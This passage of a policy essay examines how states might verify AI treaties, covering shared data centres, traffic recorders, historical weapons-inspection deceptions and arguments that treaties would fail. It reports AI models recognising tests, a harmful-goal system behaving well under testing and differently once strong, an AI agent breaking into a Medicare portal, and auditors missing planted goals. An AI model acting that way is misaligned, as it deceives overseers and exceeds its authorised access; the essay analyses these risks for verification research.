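The two sides could build a data centre together, probably in a third country, and run the sensitive checks there. Both would inspect the building and its machines, and nothing would normally go in or out unless both agreed. A chip could still contain a hidden circuit, but the circuit couldn't send secrets out if the building had no outside connections. It could falsify results, though, so the two sides might want to repeat important checks on chips from different makers.

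When software can't settle a question, Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could examine the data inside the building and report only yes or no. Afterwards, they might have to stay away from government and AI jobs for years or, in the most extreme version, live in isolation.

The host country could seize the building, so each side might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the machines at any time. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start at once, but they acknowledge security problems that have no robust published solution. They give no price, but to recompute 1% of the work of a site with 100,000 H100s, the data centre would need about 1,000 chips of its own, which would cost about $31 million before the building and guards.

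Another approach is to record what passes through a data centre's cables, using devices simple enough for both sides to understand. Cankaya and colleagues designed a traffic recorder that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. Harack and colleagues suggest that, if neither side trusts the other's recorder, each could install its own. Both recorders should produce the same fingerprints, but only the operator's would keep the underlying data.

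Recorders can use older chips with larger parts, which both sides could examine or make together. Older chips are slower, so it may only be practical to record what enters and leaves a group of AI chips. Harack and colleagues think these recorders might take as little as several months to design and install, compared with several years for new features inside AI chips. They also say the cost and difficulty of recording traffic on a large scale are unknown.

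Inspectors could also check the optical links. Glass fibre has no transistors, and neither does the passive splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design. An inspector can trace a fibre from a rack to the wall. Showing that no other link exists is much harder. Harack and colleagues explain that the operator would have to prove that no equipment in the building could send a hidden signal, and that nobody could bring in a new transmitter. This becomes harder as transmitters, and the drones that could deliver them, get smaller.

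AI chips also fail often, so an inspector might have to attend every repair. Keeping two inspectors on site around the clock would take about ten people. That would cost about $1 million a year per site at the salaries of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors.

| Approach | What both sides must trust | What could leak | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on existing chips | The chip, its maker and its resistance to the owner | Weights or test questions, if someone breaks the chip | Small trials between cooperating partners | Chips already on sale, plus software |
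| Jointly built data centre | The building, its guards and the machines inside | Everything under examination, if someone seizes or breaks into it | Not built, with serious security problems unsolved | About $31 million in chips for the example above |
| Simple traffic recorders | Parts that both can examine, and the absence of other connections | Patterns of activity, unless traffic follows a fixed schedule | Designs and a simulation | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration |
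| Inspection of optical links | The inspectors' search for hidden transmitters | The layout of the site and its bottlenecks | Inspection methods exist from nuclear treaties | About $1 million a year per site for staff |

The costs are rough and cover different things, so their sum wouldn't be a budget for a treaty. For comparison, Good Ventures lists a recommended grant of $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on confidential evaluations.

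These approaches also work better together. Fibre inspections help confirm that the recorders capture all the traffic, and inspectors can examine the recordings in the jointly built data centre. But if the search for hidden connections misses even one transmitter, that transmitter could defeat both the recorders and the building's isolation.

Even the location of military chips is sensitive, so Harack and colleagues suggest putting small data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would check a container, then its owner would move it to a secret place while sensors inside kept reporting whether anyone had opened it. But the sensors might give the location away. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or even a minor earthquake, see when each container's sensors registered it, and work out how far away each container was. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, though less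 precise sensors might also miss tampering.

### How better monitoring can make verification harder

Daley argues that this kind of conflict is typical of AI verification, where improving one part can worsen another. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues similarly that, in arms control generally, the information that confirms compliance can also give a rival a military advantage. The power supply of the hospital company's chips shows how this might happen.

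A monthly electricity total reveals few secrets, but a developer could hide a lot of work within it. The verifier therefore wants more frequent readings. Kimpson's monitor took about 200,000 a second. But Harack and colleagues cite evidence that 1,000 readings a second of a chip's power use can be enough to extract data from it, even when the chip uses confidential computing. Frequent readings can therefore take away some of the secrecy that made the inspection acceptable to the company.

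To keep the monitor's readings secret, the two sides could seal them inside it and send the verifier only alarms. Both sides would then have to trust the processor inside the monitor. If an alarm sounded, the verifier couldn't examine the readings to find out why. She could ask to visit, but that would show her more of the site than the readings would have. If the company refused, the alarm would remain unexplained. Daley expects domestic opponents of a treaty to use this kind of uncertainty to demand still more access.

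The claim holds in this example, but the problem may still get smaller at each step. The processor in the box can be much simpler than an AI chip, so both sides have a better chance of checking it. They can also limit how much it sends. At one bit a minute, it would send about 66 kilobytes a year and need around 15 million years to leak a one-terabyte model.

A limit on volume doesn't protect small secrets, though, because a few bits are enough to reveal when a laboratory started a large run. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so a state has to consider what future systems might infer from them.

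### Why Harack and colleagues are more hopeful

Harack and colleagues think states can't verify rules for computing in data centres today, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. In their summary of the findings, they allow up to five years. They expect that even then, states could verify rules for AI in weapons only to a limited extent.

The report reaches this optimistic conclusion even though it assumes that developers can split training between small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover secret military work. The report notes that its many authors, who include Aaron Scher of MIRI, don't all agree with every claim.

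Harack and colleagues disagree with Daley most over whether a verifier can get a reliable answer without learning anything else. Daley calls this *filterability*. It requires a system that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected state check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He considers it a conjecture that anyone can do this for advanced AI against a hostile state. Harack and colleagues think their designs could come close, but the designs depend on the jointly built data centre, which they acknowledge may prove infeasible. Their estimate of a few years is therefore a forecast about unsolved engineering problems, and nobody has yet shown that a working system can withstand a state's attack.

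Harack and colleagues mostly consider what a particular check or sensor would reveal and how to keep its data inside a protected system. Daley also worries about what a rival could piece together from years of permitted results. Less frequent or less detailed reports might remove that worry where better chips would not, but they would also slow detection.

Harack and colleagues' forecast depends on political will, and without it they expect AI computing to remain largely unverifiable. Daley's argument also depends on both states sharing an interest in a weaker bargain. In his example, the United States and China declare and monitor large training runs without having to limit them, so that neither is taken by surprise. He warns that even this bargain fails if the leading state expects its lead to bring a lasting monopoly. In Coe and Vaynman's model, concessions on other matters could compensate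 that state for what it gives up, but only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating without exposing too much else. Daley considers it unproven that inspections can do this for advanced AI.

Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme can't by itself verify AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, because secrets can leave and unrecorded instructions can enter through the same connection. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was such a system. A treaty could keep these agents out of verified data centres, but developers would then lose one of the main commercial uses of their models and have a strong reason to run the agents elsewhere.

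## How weapons inspectors were deceived and what they caught

No inspector has yet had to catch a government lying about AI, but governments have lied about weapons for decades. Defectors, official histories and inspectors' reports now show how some of those lies worked and what exposed them.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A British draft had included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped it when they negotiated the final text, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet Union signed in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

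The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons work in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir *Biohazard*. Western governments got a strong hint of the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* recounts that American intelligence analysts doubted this explanation, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave the United States no right to inspect the site.

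The decisive evidence came from insiders. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, defected to Britain. The University of Maryland (2013) lists him as the programme's first major defector. According to The Guardian (2001), his account led American and British leaders to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme. Alibek defected in 1992, and Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation that year. The convention had taken effect in 1975, so the violation stayed secret for 14 years before the first major defection and was publicly admitted only after 17.

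That record is discouraging for anyone relying on whistleblowers. The Guardian puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand. If 3,000 of them knew enough to expose the programme, one major defection in 14 years is a rate of about 0.002% per person per year, roughly 200 times lower than the 0.5% in the earlier example of staff reporting a violation. Soviet scientists faced closed borders and had no protected way to report violations, and many would have known only their own part of the work. A treaty could improve the first two conditions, but a state that wanted to cheat would try to recreate all three.

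Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about the top-level decisions, and the relevant documents are still classified (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Senior Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the programme was purely defensive.

The lack of inspections may also have made the Soviet leaders more willing to cheat. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but he had no inspectors' report to prove it, and the campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never stopped.

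### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and throughout the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material and installations Iraq declared. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), written when Baute ran the agency's Iraq office, admits that Iraq still kept a weapons programme secret for a decade. Much of it was in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre that also held Iraq's declared facilities.

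The inspectors checked whether Iraq's declaration was true, but had almost no way to check whether it was complete. This changed only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war, when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up the programme and gave inspectors access to any place, person or document.

Iraq kept lying about its nuclear programme. Its first declaration, in April 1991, listed only the nuclear material it had declared before the war, according to FAS. Inspectors then traced uranium-enrichment equipment to military camps. At one camp, guards kept them out at the front gate while a convoy tried to leave by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy despite warning shots. In July the foreign minister wrote to the UN with an account of Iraq's "peaceful nuclear programme", according to the UK's Iraq Inquiry report.

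The inspectors also wiped surfaces with cloths and had laboratories check them for particles of nuclear material, which are hard to clean away completely. Baute says that they had uncovered the broad extent of the programme well before August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, its former supervisor and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected. Iraq then handed over large quantities of documents before he could reveal them himself, and gave inspectors access to all the relevant staff. For the previous four years, it had tended to let them speak only to a "spokesperson" for each technical area.

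Iraq also planned to cheat at a site that inspectors were watching. The IAEA periodically checked Iraq's highly enriched uranium, which was meant for research reactors. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq intended to take this uranium after a routine inspection in November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. Coalition bombing stopped the plan. An IAEA document calls it a "blatant and readily detectable violation", which seems right, but the inspectors might have detected it only after the uranium was gone and a bomb was nearly finished.

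Access can also prevent a false accusation. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after almost four years away, and by March 2003 had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites without finding any sign that the country had revived its nuclear programme. The American-led search after the invasion found nothing to contradict them. National intelligence agencies had relied partly on defectors, and Baute warns that a defector can embellish or invent a story that nobody can check.

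### North Korea's plutonium samples

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration on 4 May 1992, saying it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from used reactor fuel once, in 1990. By July the inspectors had reason to doubt this.

The inspectors had taken samples of the declared plutonium and of the liquid waste said to come from the same operation. The mix of isotopes (variants of an element with different atomic weights) in used fuel depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one batch should match each other and the reactor's records. These samples didn't match, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown the inspectors. The analyses also suggested that there had been several operations, not one. In a 1993 briefing to the Security Council, IAEA director Hans Blix compared the two samples to gloves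 from different pairs. The laboratory couldn't tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

To find out, the inspectors needed the missing waste. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. According to a United Nations account, American satellite images showed two likely storage sites that were missing from the declaration and disguised with trees. Two officials had already visited one of them and seen a one-storey building containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed another storey below, which the builders had since covered with earth.

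North Korea said both sites were military and refused to allow sampling. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's board found it in breach, as the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out. The formal finding came eleven months after North Korea's initial declaration.

North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration is probably the best example of scientific measurement exposing a lie, but exposing it didn't solve the problem. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) states that the agency still could not verify the declaration. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

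### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had built one of these, the SS-20, at a factory in Votkinsk, Russia. It declared that it had stopped making SS-20s but would keep assembling the SS-25 there. The treaty permitted the SS-25, which had a similar first stage to the SS-20 and came in a canister of similar size and weight.

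The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 Americans to live beside the missile factory and check what came out around the clock, but not to go inside. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history on the FAS website, explains how they could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. Inspectors measured each railcar big enough to hold a banned missile and could X-ray it with a system called CargoScan. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

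The X-rays mattered because eight openings alone would have been a weak check. Suppose 50 missiles left the factory in a year and five were disguised SS-20s. Opening eight at random would give inspectors about a 60% chance of finding at least one. If only one were an SS-20, the chance would be 16%.

In March 1990 the Soviet side stopped the X-rays, arguing that the two countries hadn't yet agreed CargoScan was ready for use. One railcar stood under American guard for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets removed it, and two more left the same day without an X-ray. The American inspectors were on site and had a second way to check, which was their right to open a canister. FAS records that the Americans used this right on the first canister, photographed the scene and protested at foreign-minister level. Experts from both countries settled the technical objections, and scanning began again before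 the end of the month.

Nobody has shown that a banned missile ever left Votkinsk. The monitoring may have deterred cheating, or the Soviet Union may not have wanted to cheat. It was certainly destroying the missiles it already had. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* reports that it destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991.

The gate inspectors could not tell what other factories were making, and they went home in May 2001, according to *Making the World Safer*, a publication of DTRA, the American defence agency that took over the inspections. NTI, a nonprofit working on nuclear threats, records that the United States accused Russia from at least 2013 of violating the treaty by developing and flight-testing a banned missile, and that the United States withdrew in 2019.

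### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, a quarter of a century before Votkinsk, the two countries tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests but failed to agree on inspections. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. Daley points out in War on the Rocks that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that other disagreements remained too.

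If one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year was a nuclear test, three random inspections would find it 6% of the time and seven would find it 14% of the time. The value of either offer therefore depended on how well other evidence could narrow the list of tremors to inspect.

The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. Both countries went on testing underground. Negotiators could narrow an AI treaty in the same way, so that it covers large training runs in declared data centres but not small experiments or hidden sites. Such a treaty might be worth having, but the research it left out could make the next banned run cheaper.

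### Volkswagen's emissions software

Companies have cheated inspectors too. Volkswagen certified that its diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides, and they did in official laboratory tests. But from the 2009 model year, software in the cars detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned down the emission controls when the cars were on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University, who weren't looking for fraud, exposed the gap in 2014 by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. The first of the cars had gone on sale about seven years earlier.

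More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the cars would have passed those as well. AI models can also recognise tests, though a model may have learned to do so without anyone at the company intending it. The road test worked because anyone could get a car and measure its exhaust in normal use. A verifier could likewise buy anonymous access to a public chatbot, but not to a model that a developer uses only for its own research. She also has no instrument that measures a model's goals as directly as a sensor measures exhaust gas.

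### Baker's review of the nuclear record

Individual cases can mislead because the famous ones tend to be failures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the nuclear treaties as a group. Mauricio Baker, who later led the work on the six layers of verification, did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

| Type of treaty | Treaties covered | Main checks | Serious cases under the strongest system |
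|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | The NPT and five regional nuclear-weapon-free zones | Accounting for nuclear material and, since the 1990s, wider access to undeclared places | Undeclared nuclear activities in Iran, which the IAEA detected |
| American and Soviet or Russian arms limits | ABM, SALT I, INF, START, SORT, New START | Satellites, exchanges of data, on-site inspections | One alleged violation, Russia's banned missile, which the United States detected |
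| Test bans | Two partial bans, one on peaceful explosions, and the comprehensive ban, which isn't in force | About 300 sensors around the world | None by a member, though the sensors detected all six known North Korean tests |

Baker concludes that the strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure, but weaker versions have failed. Under the original NPT inspections, the IAEA missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Negotiators had assumed, among other things, that intelligence agencies would find such facilities and that most states couldn't build them. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice, but many states have never accepted it.

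The perfect record is based on very few attempts. A system that caught only 37% of violations would still have a 5% chance of catching three out of three. An undetected violation wouldn't appear in the record, though Baker argues that states usually want others to know once they have the bomb. Even under the best system, inspectors also take a long time to establish that a state has declared everything. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol for undeclared nuclear activities.

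The review also gives an example of how a detailed declaration can expose a lie. Syria bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told the IAEA that it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

For AI, Baker considers only large training runs on specialised chips, and expresses "qualified optimism". He thinks the foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame, if governments develop secure, affordable ways of checking chips without exposing secrets, and set up a limited system early, with powers that are easy to extend. The IAEA, for example, started with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities and only later looked for secret ones. On secrecy, Baker notes that the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and that under New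 START they put soft covers over warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing the design.

Most of the argument depends on the first preparation, which is far from finished, as the work on confidential computing shows. The second takes time, since the nuclear inspection system took about three decades and a near miss in Iraq to reach its present form.

Nuclear weapons are also where states have tried hardest to verify compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in an Uppsala University database. Nearly 40% have no oversight, not even a duty to report or consult. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without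 a successor. The count gives a minor agreement the same weight as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it is a poor measure of how much of the danger goes unchecked. It does suggest that governments often sign treaties they can't verify, and they could easily do the same with AI.

When states provide for checks on a suspected violation, they tend to assign them to an institution. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found this in nine of 13 such provisions in the Uppsala data. A rival's accusation is easier to dismiss, as North Korea tried to do when it objected that the IAEA was using information from a third party.

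### Which of these conditions AI meets

**Physical traces** exposed hidden nuclear work in North Korea and Iraq. The IAEA estimates that a weapon takes about eight kilograms of plutonium, and producing that much would leave some 1,600 cubic metres of waste. A model's weights, by contrast, fit on a single drive. AI development leaves strong traces while it is under way, because large data centres need chips, power and cooling, but a finished run leaves very little. A chip that trained a banned model looks the same afterwards as one that didn't. Verifiers therefore have to record evidence during the run, with sealed meters or fingerprints of network traffic, rather than count on collecting it later.

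Inspectors had no **access to undeclared sites** in the Soviet Union or in Iraq before 1991, the two cases where a state hid a weapons programme for a decade or more. No international inspector has such access to data centres today. The MIRI draft would provide it through challenge inspections, subject to American and Chinese vetoes. North Korea accepted the IAEA's right to make special inspections but then refused one, so the right must also be backed by a penalty that the state fears more than exposure.

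**Independent measurement** is only partly available for AI. Inspectors could count chips and meter power without trusting the developer, but the tests on the A100 showed how much computing a power reading can miss. Recomputing a training run would be closer to the North Korean samples, because inspectors could check whether two records of the same process match. This requires machines that both sides trust, and nobody has built such a facility for rival states to use. More intrusive measurements can also expose secrets.

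AI compares worst with earlier arms control on **time to respond**. The IAEA typically schedules inspections every one, three or twelve months, so that it can find missing material before a state could finish a weapon. The smallest new training run that the MIRI draft bans would take 1,000 H100s about twelve days. The North Korean samples raised doubts within about two months, which was fast for arms control, but five runs of that size could have finished one after another in that time. Periodic visits can't enforce a limit that low. It would need permanent monitoring, as at Votkinsk, and inspectors would have to know where to watch, as they did there.

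## Why rationalist researchers doubt that such treaties would hold

Rationalist researchers were arguing about AI treaties long before anyone drafted one. In 2009, Shulman described an existing debate in which some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down and others replied that competition between countries would make the rules fail. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI would be harder to control.

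Most of the doubts fall under six arguments. Few of the people who make them oppose treaties altogether, and some of the most pessimistic wrote the MIRI draft.

### AI needs only researchers and computers

Inspectors can look for the rare materials and large specialised plants that a nuclear weapon requires. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware. Verifying a treaty would require monitoring scientists and computers throughout every member state, which they called "incredibly intrusive". If they were right, inspecting data centres wouldn't be enough, because the project might be in any university or rented office.

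In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) favoured cooperation between states but shared some of this worry. He described verification as a historic weak point of nuclear arms control. He suggested that robots and nanotechnology might be better comparisons for AI than nuclear weapons, because they are easier to build in secret.

The main reply is that training a leading model now takes thousands of specialised chips, which hardly anyone can make, so computing hardware has in effect become the rare material that Shulman and Armstrong thought AI lacked. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need, according to a MIRI post on countries outside its proposed agreement. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.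 The supply outside the agreement would then shrink as existing chips wore out.

This reply is good but incomplete, because people do smuggle chips. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites this case, along with a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese entities trying to use restricted chips through cloud services. Treaty inspectors would have an advantage over today's customs officers because they could visit data centres in the buyer's country, but a government that wanted to cheat would help the smugglers.

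The reply also weakens as China's own chip industry grows. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can get under licence, while they develop alternatives, though he thinks China is probably many years behind.

The part of the argument about researchers still holds. Barnett's study found that many past improvements to AI needed few chips, so chip controls alone can't enforce a ban on research.

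### A successful cheat might be beyond punishment

If a state secretly builds a nuclear bomb, other states can still punish it afterwards. Shulman and Armstrong feared that this would not be true of AI because of a possible *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, at increasing speed. If this made research fifty times faster, a three-month lead would equal more than twelve years of research at the old pace. A country with a large enough technological lead could certainly ignore sanctions, and Shulman and Armstrong thought it might even be able to safely disarm rivals with nuclear weapons.

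A three-month lead is easy to imagine. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs at least three years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964.

A simple calculation shows what this does to deterrence. Let G be what a state gains if its secret project succeeds, L what it loses if others catch it in time, and p the chance that they do. Assume that catching the project also stops it. Cheating then pays when

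(1 − p) × G > p × L,

so deterrence requires

p > G / (G + L).

A party that cheats gains G if it goes undetected and loses L if it is caught. If G is 100 and L is 50, the verifier needs a 67% chance of catching the cheat to deter it. That rises to 95% if L is only 5, or if L stays at 50 but G grows to 1,000. Superintelligence could both raise G, since it promises an enormous gain, and lower L, since it might protect the winner from punishment.

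Detection counts only if it comes early enough for others to act on it:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

The table combines the two conditions. It assumes that the verifier has a 20% chance of finding the project each month, that other states then need two months to stop it, and that G is 100. All these numbers are invented.

| Breakout time | Months available for detection | Chance of catching the cheat in time | Smallest penalty that deters cheating |
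|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | 89% | 12 |
| 6 months | 4 | 59% | 69 |
| 3 months | 1 | 20% | 400 |
| 2 months or less | 0 | 0% | No penalty is large enough |

Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model leads to a similar result, because a shorter breakout time requires more intrusive inspections. Enforcement under the MIRI draft could also be too slow to stop a fast violator, because it starts with sanctions, then moves to cyberattacks, and only then to seizing or disabling hardware.

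The breakout time for AI is unknown, but it is probably longer than the twelve days that 1,000 H100s would need for the smallest banned training run. A violator would have to train a far more capable system and then turn it into a military or economic advantage, which might mean building factories and weapons. If that takes years, ordinary inspections have a good chance of catching the violation in time. Shulman and Armstrong's fear depends on AI making most of those steps much faster, which nobody has seen happen yet.

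One reply to their argument is that the violator may not want the prize. Shulman and Armstrong themselves stressed that an accident with advanced AI would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. Let r be the chance that the system escapes its makers' control, and D what they would lose if it did. The gain from finishing the project is then not G but

(1 − r) × G − r × D.

If G and D are both 100 and a government believes that r is 30%, the project is worth only 40 to it. With a penalty of 50, a 44% chance of being caught is then enough to deter it, down from 67% if it saw no risk. If it believes that r is 50%, the project is worth nothing. But a government that puts r at 1% would barely be affected, and Shulman and Armstrong expected the states with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk to be the most likely to take the lead, so a treaty can't rely on every leader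 fearing the risk.

The parties could also agree to act sooner. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping the agreement makes sense. She proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs, and slow or pause certain work when they appear. Her examples include a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in chip use.

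Requiring a country to stop before it reached a dangerous capability would give the verifier more time. But most of the warning signs would show up first inside the developer's offices. A developer that lies about its training runs could also lie about how much of its research is done by AI, which outsiders would have less chance of measuring than its chips.

### Nobody could tell a safe superintelligence from an unsafe one

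Suppose the hospital company tells the verifier the truth, hands over every file and lets her test the model for a year. According to this argument, she still couldn't approve a superintelligent version of the model, because neither she nor the company would know how to recognise a safe one.

The best-known version of this view comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book warns of human extinction. According to MIRI's post on countries outside the agreement, nobody can create superintelligence safely without substantially more progress in *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If so, a superintelligence built without that progress would kill everyone even if its developer declared the design honestly and an inspector confirmed the declaration.

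Shulman and Armstrong explained in 2011 how a dangerous system might pass its tests. They drew on an argument by Steve Omohundro that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and better protection against attack. A system with a harmful goal therefore has a reason to behave well while it is weak and people are testing it, and to act differently once it is strong. In blind audits since then, skilled examiners have often missed much simpler goals that researchers had planted.

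A small error rate would also add up. If an international body had a 2% chance of wrongly approving each dangerous design it reviewed, it would have a 33% chance of approving at least one out of 20. A drug regulator can withdraw a harmful medicine and learn from the mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance with superintelligence.

The argument is much weaker for systems that can't do great harm even if their goals are bad. An approval body could license the present hospital model without understanding all of its motives, as long as the body could measure the model's capabilities and found them limited. The body would need to become far stricter as systems became more capable.

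The argument also doesn't rule out a treaty that approves nothing, such as MIRI's proposed halt, under which inspectors would never have to judge a superintelligent mind. Aaron Scher, defending the draft agreement in another post for MIRI, says that if international authorities could safely oversee the development of superintelligence, MIRI would probably prefer something like "globally enforced RSPs" to a halt. (RSPs, or responsible scaling policies, require AI companies to add safeguards as their models become more capable.) He thinks this would be less dangerous than the present situation, but that the chance of losing control would still be unacceptably high.

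Shulman and Armstrong were more hopeful about approval. They thought people could very probably avoid the risks if they had plenty of time, worked carefully under central direction and gave up the approaches that looked most dangerous. They saw a treaty mainly as a way to remove the pressure to hurry.

MIRI's proposed halt only postpones the problem. The draft treaty would stop the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely, so somebody will eventually have to judge whether that is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can make that judgement today. A halt would give researchers time to learn how, but they may not succeed.

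### Better algorithms shrink the project that inspectors must find

Inspectors are good at finding large projects, but dangerous projects can get smaller as algorithms improve. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP today (an invented figure). At the speed MIRI's researchers assume, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, so the training would take 33 years. If the computing required falls threefold every year, a run started there a little over three years from now would take only one year. With 10,000 hidden chips, the low end of Scher's range for how many would escape monitoring, a one-year run would be possible after about one year, provided the owner could bring the chips together.

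MIRI proposes slowing down the research. Scher guesses that without the top 500 researchers, progress might fall to a third of its present rate. The wait would then be about nine and a half years for 1,000 chips and just over three years for 10,000. The draft would make it illegal for anyone in a member state to fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, and former AI developers could be given paid jobs in safer fields.

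The draft also lets its technical body immediately lower the limits on training runs and chip clusters if waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts for 30 days unless the executive council objects. This helps at first, but the limits can't fall very far before they affect ordinary computer owners. To offset a threefold improvement each year, the limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster would have to fall to about five after one year and below a single chip within three. Inspectors would then be looking for hardware that fits under a desk, which would bring back Shulman and Armstrong's original worry about searching every office.

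MIRI acknowledges much of this. Its researchers believe that a poor country outside the agreement would need many years of research to make up for its lack of chips, but they warn that each year of delay makes a treaty harder to enforce. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a treaty that must last for decades, but a weaker reason to doubt one that must last for five years. How long a halt would need to last depends on how quickly alignment research progresses, which nobody can predict.

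Halting research could also leave treaty members unsure what a secret project might have achieved. Some people have suggested that international authorities run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as they think a secret project could have. Scher is undecided about whether this resembles the break-ins that security teams stage to test their own defences or amounts to proposing that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff".

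### AI systems that do research

Several of the replies so far assume that AI research depends on a small number of people. Scher thinks it wouldn't be very hard to check that 500 researchers are avoiding banned work. But that check becomes pointless if an AI system can do the work instead.

Scher accepts that verification would probably be harder in that case, and gives this as one of the main reasons to conclude an agreement soon. As far as he knew when he wrote, AI systems weren't yet good enough to be driving progress, but that may not remain true. Wagman reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited accelerating AI-assisted AI development when he called in September 2026 for a slower pace.

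The MIRI draft is vulnerable here because it lets people keep running today's models, which is why Scher expects a strong legal market for AI chips to continue. If permitted models became able to do the banned research, inspectors would have to distinguish a programmer fixing a hospital's booking system from one looking for a better training method, when both are asking a model to write code.

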